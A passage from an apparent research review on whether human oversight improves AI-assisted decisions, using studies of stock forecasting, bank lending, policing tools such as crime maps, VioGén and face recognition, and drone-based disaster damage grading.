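Private information should matter most where public records are a poor guide, and the results of Cao and colleagues fit this. Analysts were more likely to beat the AI when a company was small, had shares that were hard to trade or owned many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. They also did relatively well with heavily indebted companies and those in fast-changing markets. The AI had the advantage when there was a lot of public information to process.

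Analysts' forecasts likewise improved the combined model most for companies with hard-to-trade shares, intangible assets, volatile earnings or heavy debts. Analysts working alone were at a disadvantage when companies disclosed a large volume of information, but this did not reduce what they added to the combined model. If lending is similar, the baker's application deserves more of an officer's time than a salaried customer's routine request, because the bakery's prospects are harder to judge from accounts alone.

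It is much less clear that people cope better than the AI with market shocks. The comparisons between companies adjust for differences between years, so they show which companies suit human judgement, but not whether people do better when the whole market changes. Cao and colleagues also found that analysts and the AI tended to disagree more before economic crises. They suggest that investors' optimism may influence analysts too much at such times, which would make the analysts' judgement less reliable.

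Takayanagi and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme event in which experts are right 65 per cent of the time and an AI 55 per cent, but the experts lose confidence and follow the AI. The participants in their study were not experts. A loan officer is unlikely to have private information about a recession but may know which customers it will hurt, for example that one bakery supplies a hospital and another supplies hotels. That would be a reason to let officers adjust the model's estimates for individual borrowers during a shock, but not to rely on their views about the economy.

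### Bias and inconsistency

The contacts that give people private information can also bias their judgement. The median analyst's price forecast was 8 per cent too high, while the AI's forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research on two likely reasons. Some analysts work for brokerage firms that want business from the companies the analysts assess, and analysts who depend on those companies' managers for information may not want to offend them. Similarly, a loan officer who has known the baker for years may have better information than a stranger but find it harder to refuse the baker a loan.

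Some of this bias is predictable enough for a machine to remove. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict each analyst's error from information available at the time, then subtracted the predicted error from the forecast. The corrected forecasts beat the AI in 48.2 per cent of cases, up from 44.2 per cent. Equal performance would be 50 per cent, so the correction closed about 69 per cent of the gap:

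(48.2 − 44.2) / (50 − 44.2) ≈ 0.69

Analysts' disadvantage therefore came largely from systematic errors, which a bank or broker could correct without taking the person out of the process.

Inconsistency is harder to correct because it doesn't push decisions in one direction. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, people with low confidence switched to the AI's answer in 40 per cent of disagreements when it was labelled 51 per cent accurate, while people with high confidence switched in only 30 per cent when it was labelled 80 per cent accurate. Two loan officers with the same file and the same model could reach different decisions because one felt surer that day or had read a more positive summary of the accounts.

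Discretion also lets loan officers act on prejudice, and the selective-labels problem can hide the harm. If an officer keeps refusing creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood, the bank will never see the repayments that would have exposed the mistake. Officers could record the reason for every override, including refusals, when they make it. The bank could then look for reasons that officers apply to some groups more than others, and use its random approvals to check whether those reasons predict default.

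## Policing: whether officers check the machine and who defines its task

Police forces use software to decide where to patrol, which victims need protection and whose face matches a photograph, and they often answer concerns about it by pointing to the officer who makes the final decision. British police chiefs, for example, say that officers always use risk forms for domestic abuse alongside their own judgement and experience, according to Police Professional's *Former police officer to research domestic abuse risk assessment tools*. The officer's decision is a safeguard only if officers examine the output and their changes usually improve it. A bank that lets loan officers override its model can check which borrowers repaid, but police forces have less to check against because much of what they know about crime comes from their own officers' work.

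### A crime map in Milwaukee

For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), Haque, Saxena and colleagues gave 60 people in Milwaukee an interactive crime map between May and August 2019. The participants were 39 community members, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven law enforcement agents. The map used city records of robbery, theft and vehicle theft from 2012 to 2017.

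It relied on *kernel density estimation*, a common way to turn separate incidents into a smooth picture of where crime is concentrated. The software places a small hill at the site of every recorded crime and adds the hills together. The height of the surface at a place *x* is:

f(x) = [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)] / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the sites of the *n* crimes, and K gives the shape of each hill. Many overlapping hills form a peak, or hotspot, where the software treats future crime as most likely.

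A setting called the *bandwidth* controls how wide each hill is. Suppose ten robberies have happened at each of two street corners 400 metres apart. With bell-shaped hills and a bandwidth of 100 metres, the map shows two hotspots. With a bandwidth of 250 metres, the hills merge into one hotspot that peaks halfway between the corners, where nobody has been robbed. A narrow bandwidth can make chance clusters look important, and a wide one can hide real differences between streets.

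Participants could set the bandwidth anywhere from half to twice its default value, and could also change the shape of the hills and how the software measured distance. They looked at three maps, each more blurred than the last, and estimated the smallest and largest number of hotspots. They then placed five circles, each covering the area that one patrol car could handle.

| Group | People | Changed the settings? | Overestimate of hotspots (minimum, maximum) | Where they put patrol cars |
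|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community members | 39 | Often | 8.8, 13.6 | Mostly spread out |
| Technical experts | 14 | Often | 15.6, 21.2 | Mostly spread out |
| Officers | 7 | Never | 13.4, 18.3 | Close together |

None of the officers changed a setting, even when the researchers urged them to. One said that such algorithms usually give a satisfactory result. Haque and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees. But they did not vary which map people saw first, so they can't show that a different map would have changed the officers' decisions. The officers were not careless, since on average they reported more mental effort than the other groups and spent a long time comparing the hotspots with junctions they knew. But they did not test how much the map depended on its settings.

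The main text also reports that officers greatly overestimated the number of hotspots while the other two groups came much closer. But in the averages from the paper's appendix, shown in the table, only the community members came much closer, and the technical experts overestimated more than the officers did. There is also no single correct count, because the number of hotspots depends partly on the bandwidth.

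With only seven officers, the comparison between groups is weak evidence about police in general. The study also measured no policing outcomes, such as crimes prevented or response times. Nobody placed patrol cars without the map, so the results can't show augmentation or synergy.

### What the map predicts and what officers need

The placement of the patrol cars suggests another reason why officers left the settings alone, which is that they were using the same map as the other participants to solve a different problem. Most of the other participants spread the cars out so that more neighbourhoods would see a police presence. Officers put them close together so that a car in trouble could get help quickly, and they asked for more than five cars.

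The map estimated where recorded crime was densest. Officers were more interested in particular junctions, the borders between police districts and the links between different kinds of crime. They wanted to add information from investigations, because the map could show that crime had risen in an area but not why. Changing the bandwidth would not have supplied any of this. Haque and colleagues call the problem a "target-construct mismatch", meaning that the system predicts something other than what its users need to know.

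This makes overrides hard to judge. An officer who sends a car to a district border instead of the largest hotspot may fully accept the map's estimate but have a different goal. Someone who scored that choice by the number of crimes in the patrolled area would count it as a mistake.

For *Beyond Use-Cases* (2024), Kearney, Hron and colleagues interviewed 40 Police Scotland employees, including operational officers, analysts and leaders. The staff distanced themselves from face recognition and risk assessment, and were more concerned that leaders and frontline officers wanted different things from data. They also feared that police work that is hard to record would be valued less.

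Police forces can also give officers more or less freedom to depart from a prediction. Earlier research by Meijer and colleagues contrasted Berlin, where an "algorithmic cage" brought tighter control from above, with Amsterdam, where an "algorithmic colleague" left room for professional judgement. "Colleague" here describes the officers' freedom, which is also what defines a tool, even though the word suggests a teammate.

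### Trust in advice that confirms a hunch

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how officers respond when AI advice goes against their judgement. They showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system predicted escape routes and recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally choose. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expected the suspects to head for the motorway.

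The system recommended either the expected place or the other one, with or without an explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7 and chose where to go.

| Recommendation | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, by about 0.4 points (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 0.6). Explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Average trust in advice that didn't match was still above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought.

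They interpret the result as confirmation bias, but the behaviour could also be sensible, since an officer with good reason to expect the motorway also has reason to doubt a system that recommends somewhere else. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't distinguish under-reliance from good judgement. It does suggest that officers may stop a recommendation that surprises them but will probably let through a wrong one that fits their expectations or prejudices.

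A later experiment did include correct answers, although the researchers made them up. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people without police experience to choose places to patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes from a fictional officer's diary, made a first choice, saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Some also saw an explanation, as text, pictures or both.

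By design, the AI was right in four rounds and the diary notes pointed to the right place in five. At least one of the two was right in seven. The retired officers chose correctly about four times on average and the others about three times. Neither group did better than the AI alone, and both did worse than someone who always followed the notes would have. Explanations did not help either group tell good advice from bad. Retired officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust, but this is weak evidence because there were only 12 officers across four conditions.

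Twelve of the participants without police experience said they followed the AI when its explanation was hard to understand, because checking it was too much work. That fits the results of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

### How often officers change a risk score

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers ask the woman a series of questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the level, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an external audit by Eticas, concludes from the same figure that police have left the decision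 to an algorithm.

The share of scores that officers keep can't by itself show whether they catch the software's errors. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and officers change 50 scores, keeping 95 per cent. They may have changed exactly the 50 wrong scores, or they may have picked 50 cases at random and found only about two or three of the errors.

Officers also influence a score before they see it, because they ask the questions and record the answers. *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse* examined this in England and Wales, where police use a similar form called DASH. Victims' recorded answers varied with the officer who completed the form, most on questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and least on physical injuries. If an officer misses signs of control, the score will probably be too low, and the same officer is then expected to notice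 the error.

Two Spanish cases show that both accepting and changing a risk score can be disastrous. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes another case in which the algorithm rated a woman as low risk and officers, without further inquiries, lowered the rating to "not appreciated", meaning no apparent risk. In 2020 a court found the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

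About 14 per cent of women rated as low risk and 8 per cent of those rated as negligible risk reported further harm, according to figures from the same ministry quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. The errors can be serious, but these figures don't measure how often an officer working without the software would have made them.

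Spain introduced a new protocol in January 2025 with the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the 95 per cent figure describes the earlier one. The system still matters to the debate about human oversight because, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), it is likely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

In Spain the worry is that officers defer to the risk score, but police can also complete a risk assessment and then make little use of it, as seems to have happened in New Brunswick, Canada. *Risk mitigation strategies to reduce Intimate Partner Violence recidivism* (2025) examined 227 files from a police force there. Officers had completed a standard risk checklist in 87.7 per cent of cases, but completing it had no significant relationship with the steps they took to reduce the risk.

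### Whether the changes are improvements

The most direct evidence on whether people improve risk scores comes from tools that predict reoffending, which police, probation and prison staff use. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of eight such tools that let assessors change the calculated risk level. When assessors changed an offender's level, accuracy fell from 0.674 (95 per cent interval 0.638 to 0.711) to 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overrides therefore removed almost half of the tools' advantage over guessing in these cases.

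This supports Meehl's warning that experts make too many exceptions to a formula. But a justified override can look like a mistake if it works. If an assessor correctly raises someone's risk level and the closer supervision that follows prevents a crime, the records will show a high-risk person who did not reoffend. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that overrides improve accuracy on average, but it may exaggerate how much they reduce it.

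*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues more broadly against relying on people to correct public-sector algorithms. In the experiments it reviews, people typically made the wrong decisions about when and how to depart from algorithmic advice. It also argues that human discretion can add new bias and inconsistency. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which decision-makers were more likely to trust AI advice that matched their stereotypes. If officers do the same, their review could make decisions less fair even when they reject some bad recommendations.

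The best counter-evidence comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who took calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The software sometimes displayed a miscalculated risk score. Staff were more likely to override a score that was badly wrong, even though many of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They were better at catching scores that were too low than ones that were too high.

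These workers had information of their own, and some scores were far from what it suggested. Their situation was close to the one safe arrangement Peng and colleagues identified, in which one side steps in only to fix the other's obvious errors. A police officer may be able to do the same after seeing a victim's fear or a broken door that the questionnaire did not cover. Improving a score that is only slightly wrong is much harder, and an officer who relies on a general impression could easily make it worse.

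### Face matches and street alerts

Officers who review face-recognition matches have a particularly difficult task. The software searches a database for the faces that most resemble a photograph of the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, it may still return the closest lookalikes, who are the strangers a person would find hardest to rule out. The officer is then likely to make the same mistake as the software.

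In an invented example, a force makes 100 searches, and the suspect is in the database for 60 of them. An officer accepts the right person in 48 of those searches, and a lookalike in 8 of the other 40. One in seven accepted matches is then an innocent person, even though the officer rejected most of the lookalikes. A second officer looking at the same two photographs might well make the same mistakes. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as proof that the person was in another city, would be a better check.

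Review also requires the force to know that a search took place. Chohlas-Wood (2026), a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, describes such a failure in *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*. In 2020 reporters found that more than 40 members of the department had signed up for free trials of the face-recognition service Clearview AI and run over 11,000 searches. The department issued clearer rules a few weeks later.

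With some systems, officers can discover an error only by confronting someone, so the mistake affects that person before it is corrected. In a month-long trial of weapon scanners on the New York subway, the machines raised 118 false alarms and led police to 12 knives and no guns. In Chicago, police sent officers to possible shootings based on alerts from ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) recounts investigations that found ShotSpotter was inaccurate and increased unconstitutional stops.

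### How patrols shape the data

Officers' own experience is a poor check on a crime map if earlier patrols shaped both. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 offences a month, of which residents report 40. The force has one spare patrol, which finds another 20 offences wherever it goes. In the first month it happens to go to North. The records then show 60 offences in North and 40 in South, so the software sends the patrol to North again. The next month's records look the same, so the patrol stays in North.

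The error can persist even if South becomes more dangerous. If offences there rise to 120 and residents still report 40 per cent, the records will show 48, fewer than North's 60. Mehrotra and colleagues cite work by Ensign and colleagues on such *feedback loops*, in which software keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates. They also cite Lum and Isaac's finding that predictive systems can intensify surveillance in places that police already watch closely.

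An officer who has spent months in North will agree with the map because they have seen more crime there. The officer's experience and the map's data come from the same patrols, so their agreement only looks like independent confirmation. Treating it as independent is similar to the mistake made by the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice.

Risk scores for individual victims have a related problem. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that data on domestic violence usually omit what the police did. If officers protect a woman in serious danger and no further violence follows, her case looks low-risk in the data. A model trained on such records could learn to underestimate the danger to women like her. As with a bank's selective labels, an earlier decision affects the data, but here it changes the outcome rather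 than hiding it.

Using only crimes that residents report would weaken the feedback loop between patrols and crime records, but would not remove bias. An officer in Milwaukee said that police must respond when someone reports a "suspicious" person, even if the caller's only apparent reason is that the person is Black. A force could also send some patrols to randomly chosen areas and compare what they find, much as a bank might approve a few applicants it would normally refuse. This would show crime in neglected areas more accurately, but would also bring more police attention to the people who live there.

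Feedback also makes it hard to tell whether predictive patrols work. A patrol can deter crime and also find more of it, so recorded offences may rise or fall regardless of how safe an area is. A fair trial would randomly assign areas or days to the software's plan or an experienced analyst's plan, then compare offences that come to light without a patrol, such as burglaries. Kearney and colleagues report that UK forces gave up PredPol, a system that predicts where and when crime will occur, after unsuccessful trials and public controversy.

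A trial of AI report-writing shows why police forces should measure results themselves. Axon advertises that its Draft One system, which drafts police reports from body-camera recordings, halves the time officers spend writing them. Chohlas-Wood cites a randomised experiment by independent researchers that found no reduction in writing time.

### The case for police AI and the objections to it

Supporters can reply that police need some way to allocate scarce time, and that an officer's habits may be less accurate and harder to inspect than a formula. The Star reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, despite its failures. Officers in Milwaukee said crime data helped them decide how many cars a shift needed. Some residents also liked the map, for example as a guide to where to buy a home.

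Software can also help the public examine the police. As of 2019, New York's officers recorded about two years' worth of body-camera video every week, far more than supervisors could watch. Chohlas-Wood proposes that AI pick out short clips of good and bad conduct for supervisors to judge. Rotaru and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts crime in Chicago, and they also used it to look for bias in enforcement. They found that arrests rose with crime in wealthier areas but fell in poorer areas without a matching fall in crime. No police force had deployed the algorithm when Ziosi and Pruss wrote about it.

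Opponents cite specific failures. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) records a workshop where community organisers described lists of people whom police considered dangerous. An official audit of a Los Angeles database of 637 "chronic offenders" found that 112 had no points under the department's own criteria. Chicago's list was meant to identify the hundred most violent offenders in the city, but eventually included almost half of its young Black men. The city ended the list in 2019, after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased.

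The Los Angeles audit casts particular doubt on the idea that people act as a safeguard, because those running the programme left names on the list that its own rules did not justify. Speakers at the workshop also worried that a label such as "dangerous" could change how officers treat someone, and that an appearance of objectivity could help excuse civil rights violations.

Some objections would remain even if the predictions were accurate. Several residents in Milwaukee asked whether police would use the map to protect people or to find places to write tickets, and one thought police should focus on violence instead of theft. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 researchers, public employees and members of community organisations in and around Chicago, who were similarly divided over how to respond to the same evidence of bias in enforcement. Some wanted to allocate patrols more fairly, while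 others wanted to reject predictive policing and spend the money on repairing communities.

An officer who overrides one hotspot can't settle a disagreement about what the system is for, because someone else has already decided which crimes to map and that the response will be a patrol. Haque and colleagues therefore want officers to be able to contest where resources go, and residents to be able to contest the system's purpose.

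## Disaster assessment: whether people catch errors on unfamiliar scenes

After a hurricane or earthquake, emergency managers need to know which buildings are damaged so they can decide where to send search teams and aid. Satellites and drones can photograph the area quickly, but people struggle to look through so many pictures. An AI system can grade the damage to every building in minutes, and a person can then check the grades. That check matters most when the scene is unlike anything in the system's training data, but the person may also have the least experience with such scenes.

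### Grading damage from the air

Many researchers grade buildings on the Joint Damage Scale, which its designers developed for aerial images with advice from US federal agencies.

| Grade | Typical signs from above |
|---|---|
| No damage | No flooding, burn marks or harm to the roof or structure |
| Minor damage | Missing roof tiles, slight burns or some water around the building |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof missing, or flood water or mud all around the building |
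| Destroyed | Collapsed, burnt out, completely under water or gone |
| Unclassified | No obvious building where the map shows one |

A typical system takes building outlines from an existing map and lays them over the new image. It grades each pixel inside an outline, then combines those grades into one grade for the building. If the outline is in the wrong place, the system may grade a garden or a neighbouring roof instead.

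Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *HASTE* why each disaster is a new problem. Pictures from before the event may be years old or missing, the damage may look nothing like past damage, and the camera, resolution and viewing angle change from one response to the next. They cite a study of 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on new ones.

AI can do more in a disaster than grade damage. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies and sorted them into four areas: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. The systems include software that sorts tweets after volunteers have labelled a sample, drones that detect screams, and a language model that drafts response plans for people to approve. Domfeh and Dancy found that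 researchers had tested many systems only in narrow settings, and they call for more real-world deployments.

### How people explain damage

To find out what kind of explanation might help someone check an AI's grade, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, first studied how people explain their own grades. They recruited 60 online workers in the US, who practised on 27 pairs of satellite images from before and after a disaster. Each person then graded ten more pairs, marked the evidence and wrote an explanation meant to convince other people. Four kinds of explanation were common:

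- Causal explanations connected the damage to an event. For example, signs of flooding around a house suggested that water had damaged it.
- Comparisons pointed to differences between the images from before and after.
- Extent explanations described how much of the building was damaged, such as half of the roof.
- Scene-wide explanations relied on how many other buildings or how much of the surrounding area had suffered.

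Comparisons were the most common explanations, probably in part because the screen showed the two images side by side. Some people gave reasons for being unsure. *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (Shin, Holstein and colleagues, 2021), an early report on this experiment, quotes a participant puzzled by a building that seemed to have gone up since the disaster. Such explanations were too rare for the researchers to test how they affected other people.

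Accuracy varied widely between scenes. People did best on two wildfire scenes in which the building had burnt to the ground. On the two hardest scenes, a flood and an earthquake with several buildings in view, nobody marked the right building.

### When the explanation comes with a wrong answer

In the second study, Morrison and colleagues showed these explanations to 60 new participants as if an AI had written them. Everyone graded four scenes. The supposed AI graded three scenes correctly, but it marked the right place in only one of those three, part of the right place in another and the wrong place in the third. It graded the fourth scene incorrectly.

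For each scene, participants first saw only the images. They then saw, in turn, the AI's grade, its marks on the image, short notes on those marks and an overall explanation. At every stage they graded the damage and put a pin on it. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 15 so that each kind of explanation appeared once with each type of right or wrong answer.

When the AI's grade was wrong, people who first saw the grade alone and then a full causal explanation became more accurate, while people who saw any of the other three kinds of explanation became less accurate. The difference between causal explanations and each other kind was statistically significant. Most of the improvement came when the written notes appeared. One participant disagreed with the AI's reasoning and took this as a sign that their own first answer had been right. This fits Fok and Weld's argument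 about verifiability, because a reader can reject a claim that flooding damaged a house if there is no sign of water.

When the AI graded the damage correctly but marked the wrong place, causal explanations drew more people's pins away from the damaged building than comparisons or extent explanations did. The pins shifted as soon as the marks appeared, and people became more confident. For example, the AI might correctly report major damage in a street but mark the house next door. Someone who agrees with the grade may notice mud near the marked house and build a plausible story around it. A study that scored only the grade would count this as a success, even though a repair crew would go to the wrong address.

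These results are suggestive at best, because Morrison and colleagues could not show every kind of explanation with the same image. When the AI's grade was wrong, the causal explanation came with one of the two wildfire scenes that people in the first study had found easiest, while the extent explanation came with one of the two hardest scenes. People may have caught the AI's error in the wildfire scene simply because the damage was obvious. The researchers compared changes in accuracy instead of final scores to adjust for such differences, but a clear image also makes it easier to recover from bad advice.

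The benefit also depends on the baseline. When the AI's grade was wrong, the change in accuracy from people's unaided first grades to their final ones did not differ significantly among the four kinds of explanation. Causal explanations may therefore have undone some of the harm from seeing a wrong grade without making people more accurate than they were unaided. Each group had 15 people, so one person's answer changes a group's accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

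The study can't show augmentation or synergy. The researchers picked the "AI" answers from the first study for being right or wrong, so the "AI" had no accuracy of its own to compare with.

### A drone system in two hurricanes

Drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, and local agencies can send them out themselves. But drone teams at recent disasters have delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene can interpret. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first AI system to grade building damage in drone images during real disaster responses. Florida used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

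The developers used images from ten earlier disasters, in which 130 people had labelled 21,716 buildings. According to PreventionWeb, the labellers were high-school students in Texas and Pennsylvania. The developers trained eight models on 17,624 labels from six of the disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from the other four: two hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado. Testing on disasters left out of training gives a better idea of how a model will perform on a new one.

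They scored the models by *macro F1*, which rewards a model for recognising every grade of damage, including rare ones. For each grade, precision (P) is the share of buildings given that grade that deserve it, and recall (R) is the share of buildings deserving it that receive it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a storm destroys 100 buildings and a model labels 80 buildings as destroyed, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75 per cent, its recall is 60 per cent and its F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all five grades. If 90 of 100 buildings are undamaged, a model that calls every building undamaged is right 90 per cent of the time, but its macro F1 is only about 0.19.

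The best model had a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Some of what it had learned clearly carried over to new disasters, but a person checking its output would still have many errors to find.

During the two hurricanes, the system graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing. The research team inspected all of its output before passing anything to emergency managers. The system was a tool, since the team could correct or withhold its results.

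### What the inspectors caught

The clearest case of people catching a failure comes from Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Hurricane Helene. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, report that the drone team had a poor internet connection and sent a reduced version of the image, about 15 times coarser than another image from the same storm. The researchers judged the resulting grades invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the system on the full image, 82.6 per cent of the grades changed.

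They also had to move the building outlines, which did not line up with the image. On the full Dekle Beach image, correcting the outlines changed 39.1 per cent of the grades. This figure measures how often two runs of the system disagreed. The paper on the deployment describes it as a loss of performance of at least 39.1 per cent, but nobody had established which grades were right. The figure also comes from only one map, with 46 outlines. In the larger test on past disasters, misaligned outlines lowered the best model's macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524.

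The inspectors were the system's own developers, who knew what resolution it needed and how a misplaced outline could cause errors. They could reject the whole Dekle Beach map without judging any single house. Noticing that one roof among hundreds should be rated "major" instead of "minor" is much harder, and the accounts of the deployment give no count of how many such errors the inspectors found or missed.

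Careful inspection also takes time. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people rejected an AI's wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. At 25 seconds per building, an inspector would need almost three hours to check all 415, about ten times as long as the computing.

Waiting for images caused more delay than computing did. In every case, the researchers received the images about a day after hearing that a flight had collected them. The developers expect that running the system in the field could bring decisions forward by at least a day, but they did not measure any effect on the response. The deployment shows that the AI can grade buildings quickly, but not that aid reached people sooner or that emergency managers made better decisions. It also can't show augmentation or synergy, because there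 are no scores for people working alone.

Without AI, some places may get no damage assessment at all. PreventionWeb quotes Robin Murphy, one of the developers, as arguing that AI is valuable to rural counties that own cheap drones but can't afford to inspect buildings in person. A rough map may be useful there if its users know how rough it is.

### Emergency managers and the 2026 exercise

The people who receive the maps may not be well placed to check them. The developers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised by how little the practitioners asked about accuracy. Only one question was about how the developers had evaluated the model. Practitioners mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine said they expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

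Their priorities were reasonable, because people can't use even a correct map if they can't open it. After Hurricane Debby, the only mapping specialist at one emergency centre was soon overwhelmed, so the developers added spreadsheets and documents with street addresses. But people who receive only a list of addresses and grades have no image to check it against, so whoever inspected the output earlier remains responsible for catching errors.

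*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a large exercise in May 2026 in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri sent images to a data manager, who ran a newer version of the system and checked the results. Emergency managers usually have no direct contact with the drone teams or the data manager, and expect the maps to be correct. Manzini and colleagues say the check requires someone skilled in machine learning, and warn that releasing unchecked results could make developers legally liable.

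The exercise produced nine maps with 320 buildings, only 31 of them damaged. The system's *micro F1* for buildings, which here equals the share graded correctly, was 0.834. This can't be compared with the earlier macro F1, and a program that called every building undamaged could have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues call the building system mature, but an exercise without a disaster is weak evidence for that. The system also performed well in Missouri, which is encouraging because its training data included no similar terrain. However, an earlier version had struggled with images from the mountains of Pennsylvania.

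The system failed badly on roads. It labelled 35.3 per cent of their length as damaged, when about 5 per cent was, and on one map it marked nearly 80 per cent as totally damaged. Shadows, dark tar and misplaced road lines caused errors. Anyone who looked at the pictures could see the roads were fine, so this was another map-wide error. Florida planned to use the building system, but not the road system, in the 2026 hurricane season.

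### Teaching the AI about the new scene

People can also help before the AI makes mistakes. With Microsoft's HASTE platform, an analyst labels some buildings or areas in images of the new disaster, and the software trains a model on those labels to grade the rest. The analyst can review the result, add labels and train again. This lets the analyst supply local knowledge that a model trained on past disasters lacks.

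Robinson and colleagues tested one version of this approach on images from past disasters, using a measure on which guessing would score 0.5. With labels for 1 per cent of the training buildings (a few dozen per disaster), the best new models scored 0.84. A conventional network trained on all the labels scored 0.88. With 10 per cent of the labels, the best new model scored 0.91.

HASTE and its predecessors have supported responses to 31 events since early 2023, including earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026. The table shows results from some of the other events.

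| Response | Share of damaged buildings found (recall) | Share of flagged buildings that were damaged (precision) | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, Mississippi, 2023 | 80% | 86% | Inspections on the ground |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | 96% | 82% | People's reading of the images |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | 86% | 71% | People's reading of the images |
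| Hurricane Melissa, St Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | 76% | 91% | People's reading of the images |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, 2026 | 97% | 79% | People's reading of the images |

Nobody could inspect every grade at this scale. The Black River images covered 110,000 building outlines, but cloud hid 65,000 of them. At 10 seconds each, checking the other 45,000 would take 125 hours. Analysts check a sample to estimate the error rate and the total number of damaged buildings. For Black River, they estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, with a 95 per cent interval of 26,000 to 37,000. The estimate helps an aid agency decide how much shelter to send, but most of the wrong grades for individual houses remain on the map.

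Robinson and colleagues do not report how well analysts would have done in the same time without the AI, so these responses don't show augmentation. In an outside evaluation against conditions on the ground, their map of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey correctly classified 94 per cent of undamaged health facilities but only 43 per cent of damaged ones, partly because the method did not count rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline.

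### When the human labels disagree

Most of these scores measure agreement with people who looked at pictures, and those people can be wrong too. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People applied the Joint Damage Scale to both sets of images, and reviewers checked their work. A committee reviewing the satellite labels changed 23.9 per cent of them.

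The final drone and satellite labels still disagreed for 29 per cent of the buildings. This is the lowest estimate because, for buildings with several satellite pictures, it uses the satellite label that best matched the drone label. Labels from different satellite pictures of the same building disagreed only 7.4 per cent of the time, so inconsistency between satellite pictures can't explain most of the disagreement with the drone labels.

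Labels made from satellite images showed less damage than labels made from drone images. When the drone images showed minor damage to a building, its satellite label was more often "undamaged" than "minor damage". The two sources gave similar totals for destroyed buildings, which are easier to recognise from a distance.

The sharper drone images may well be closer to the truth, but Manzini and colleagues had no inspections from the ground to confirm this. If each building has one correct grade, at least one label must be wrong wherever the two disagree. With *e* for the error rate of each set of labels:

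*e*(drone) + *e*(satellite) ≥ 0.29

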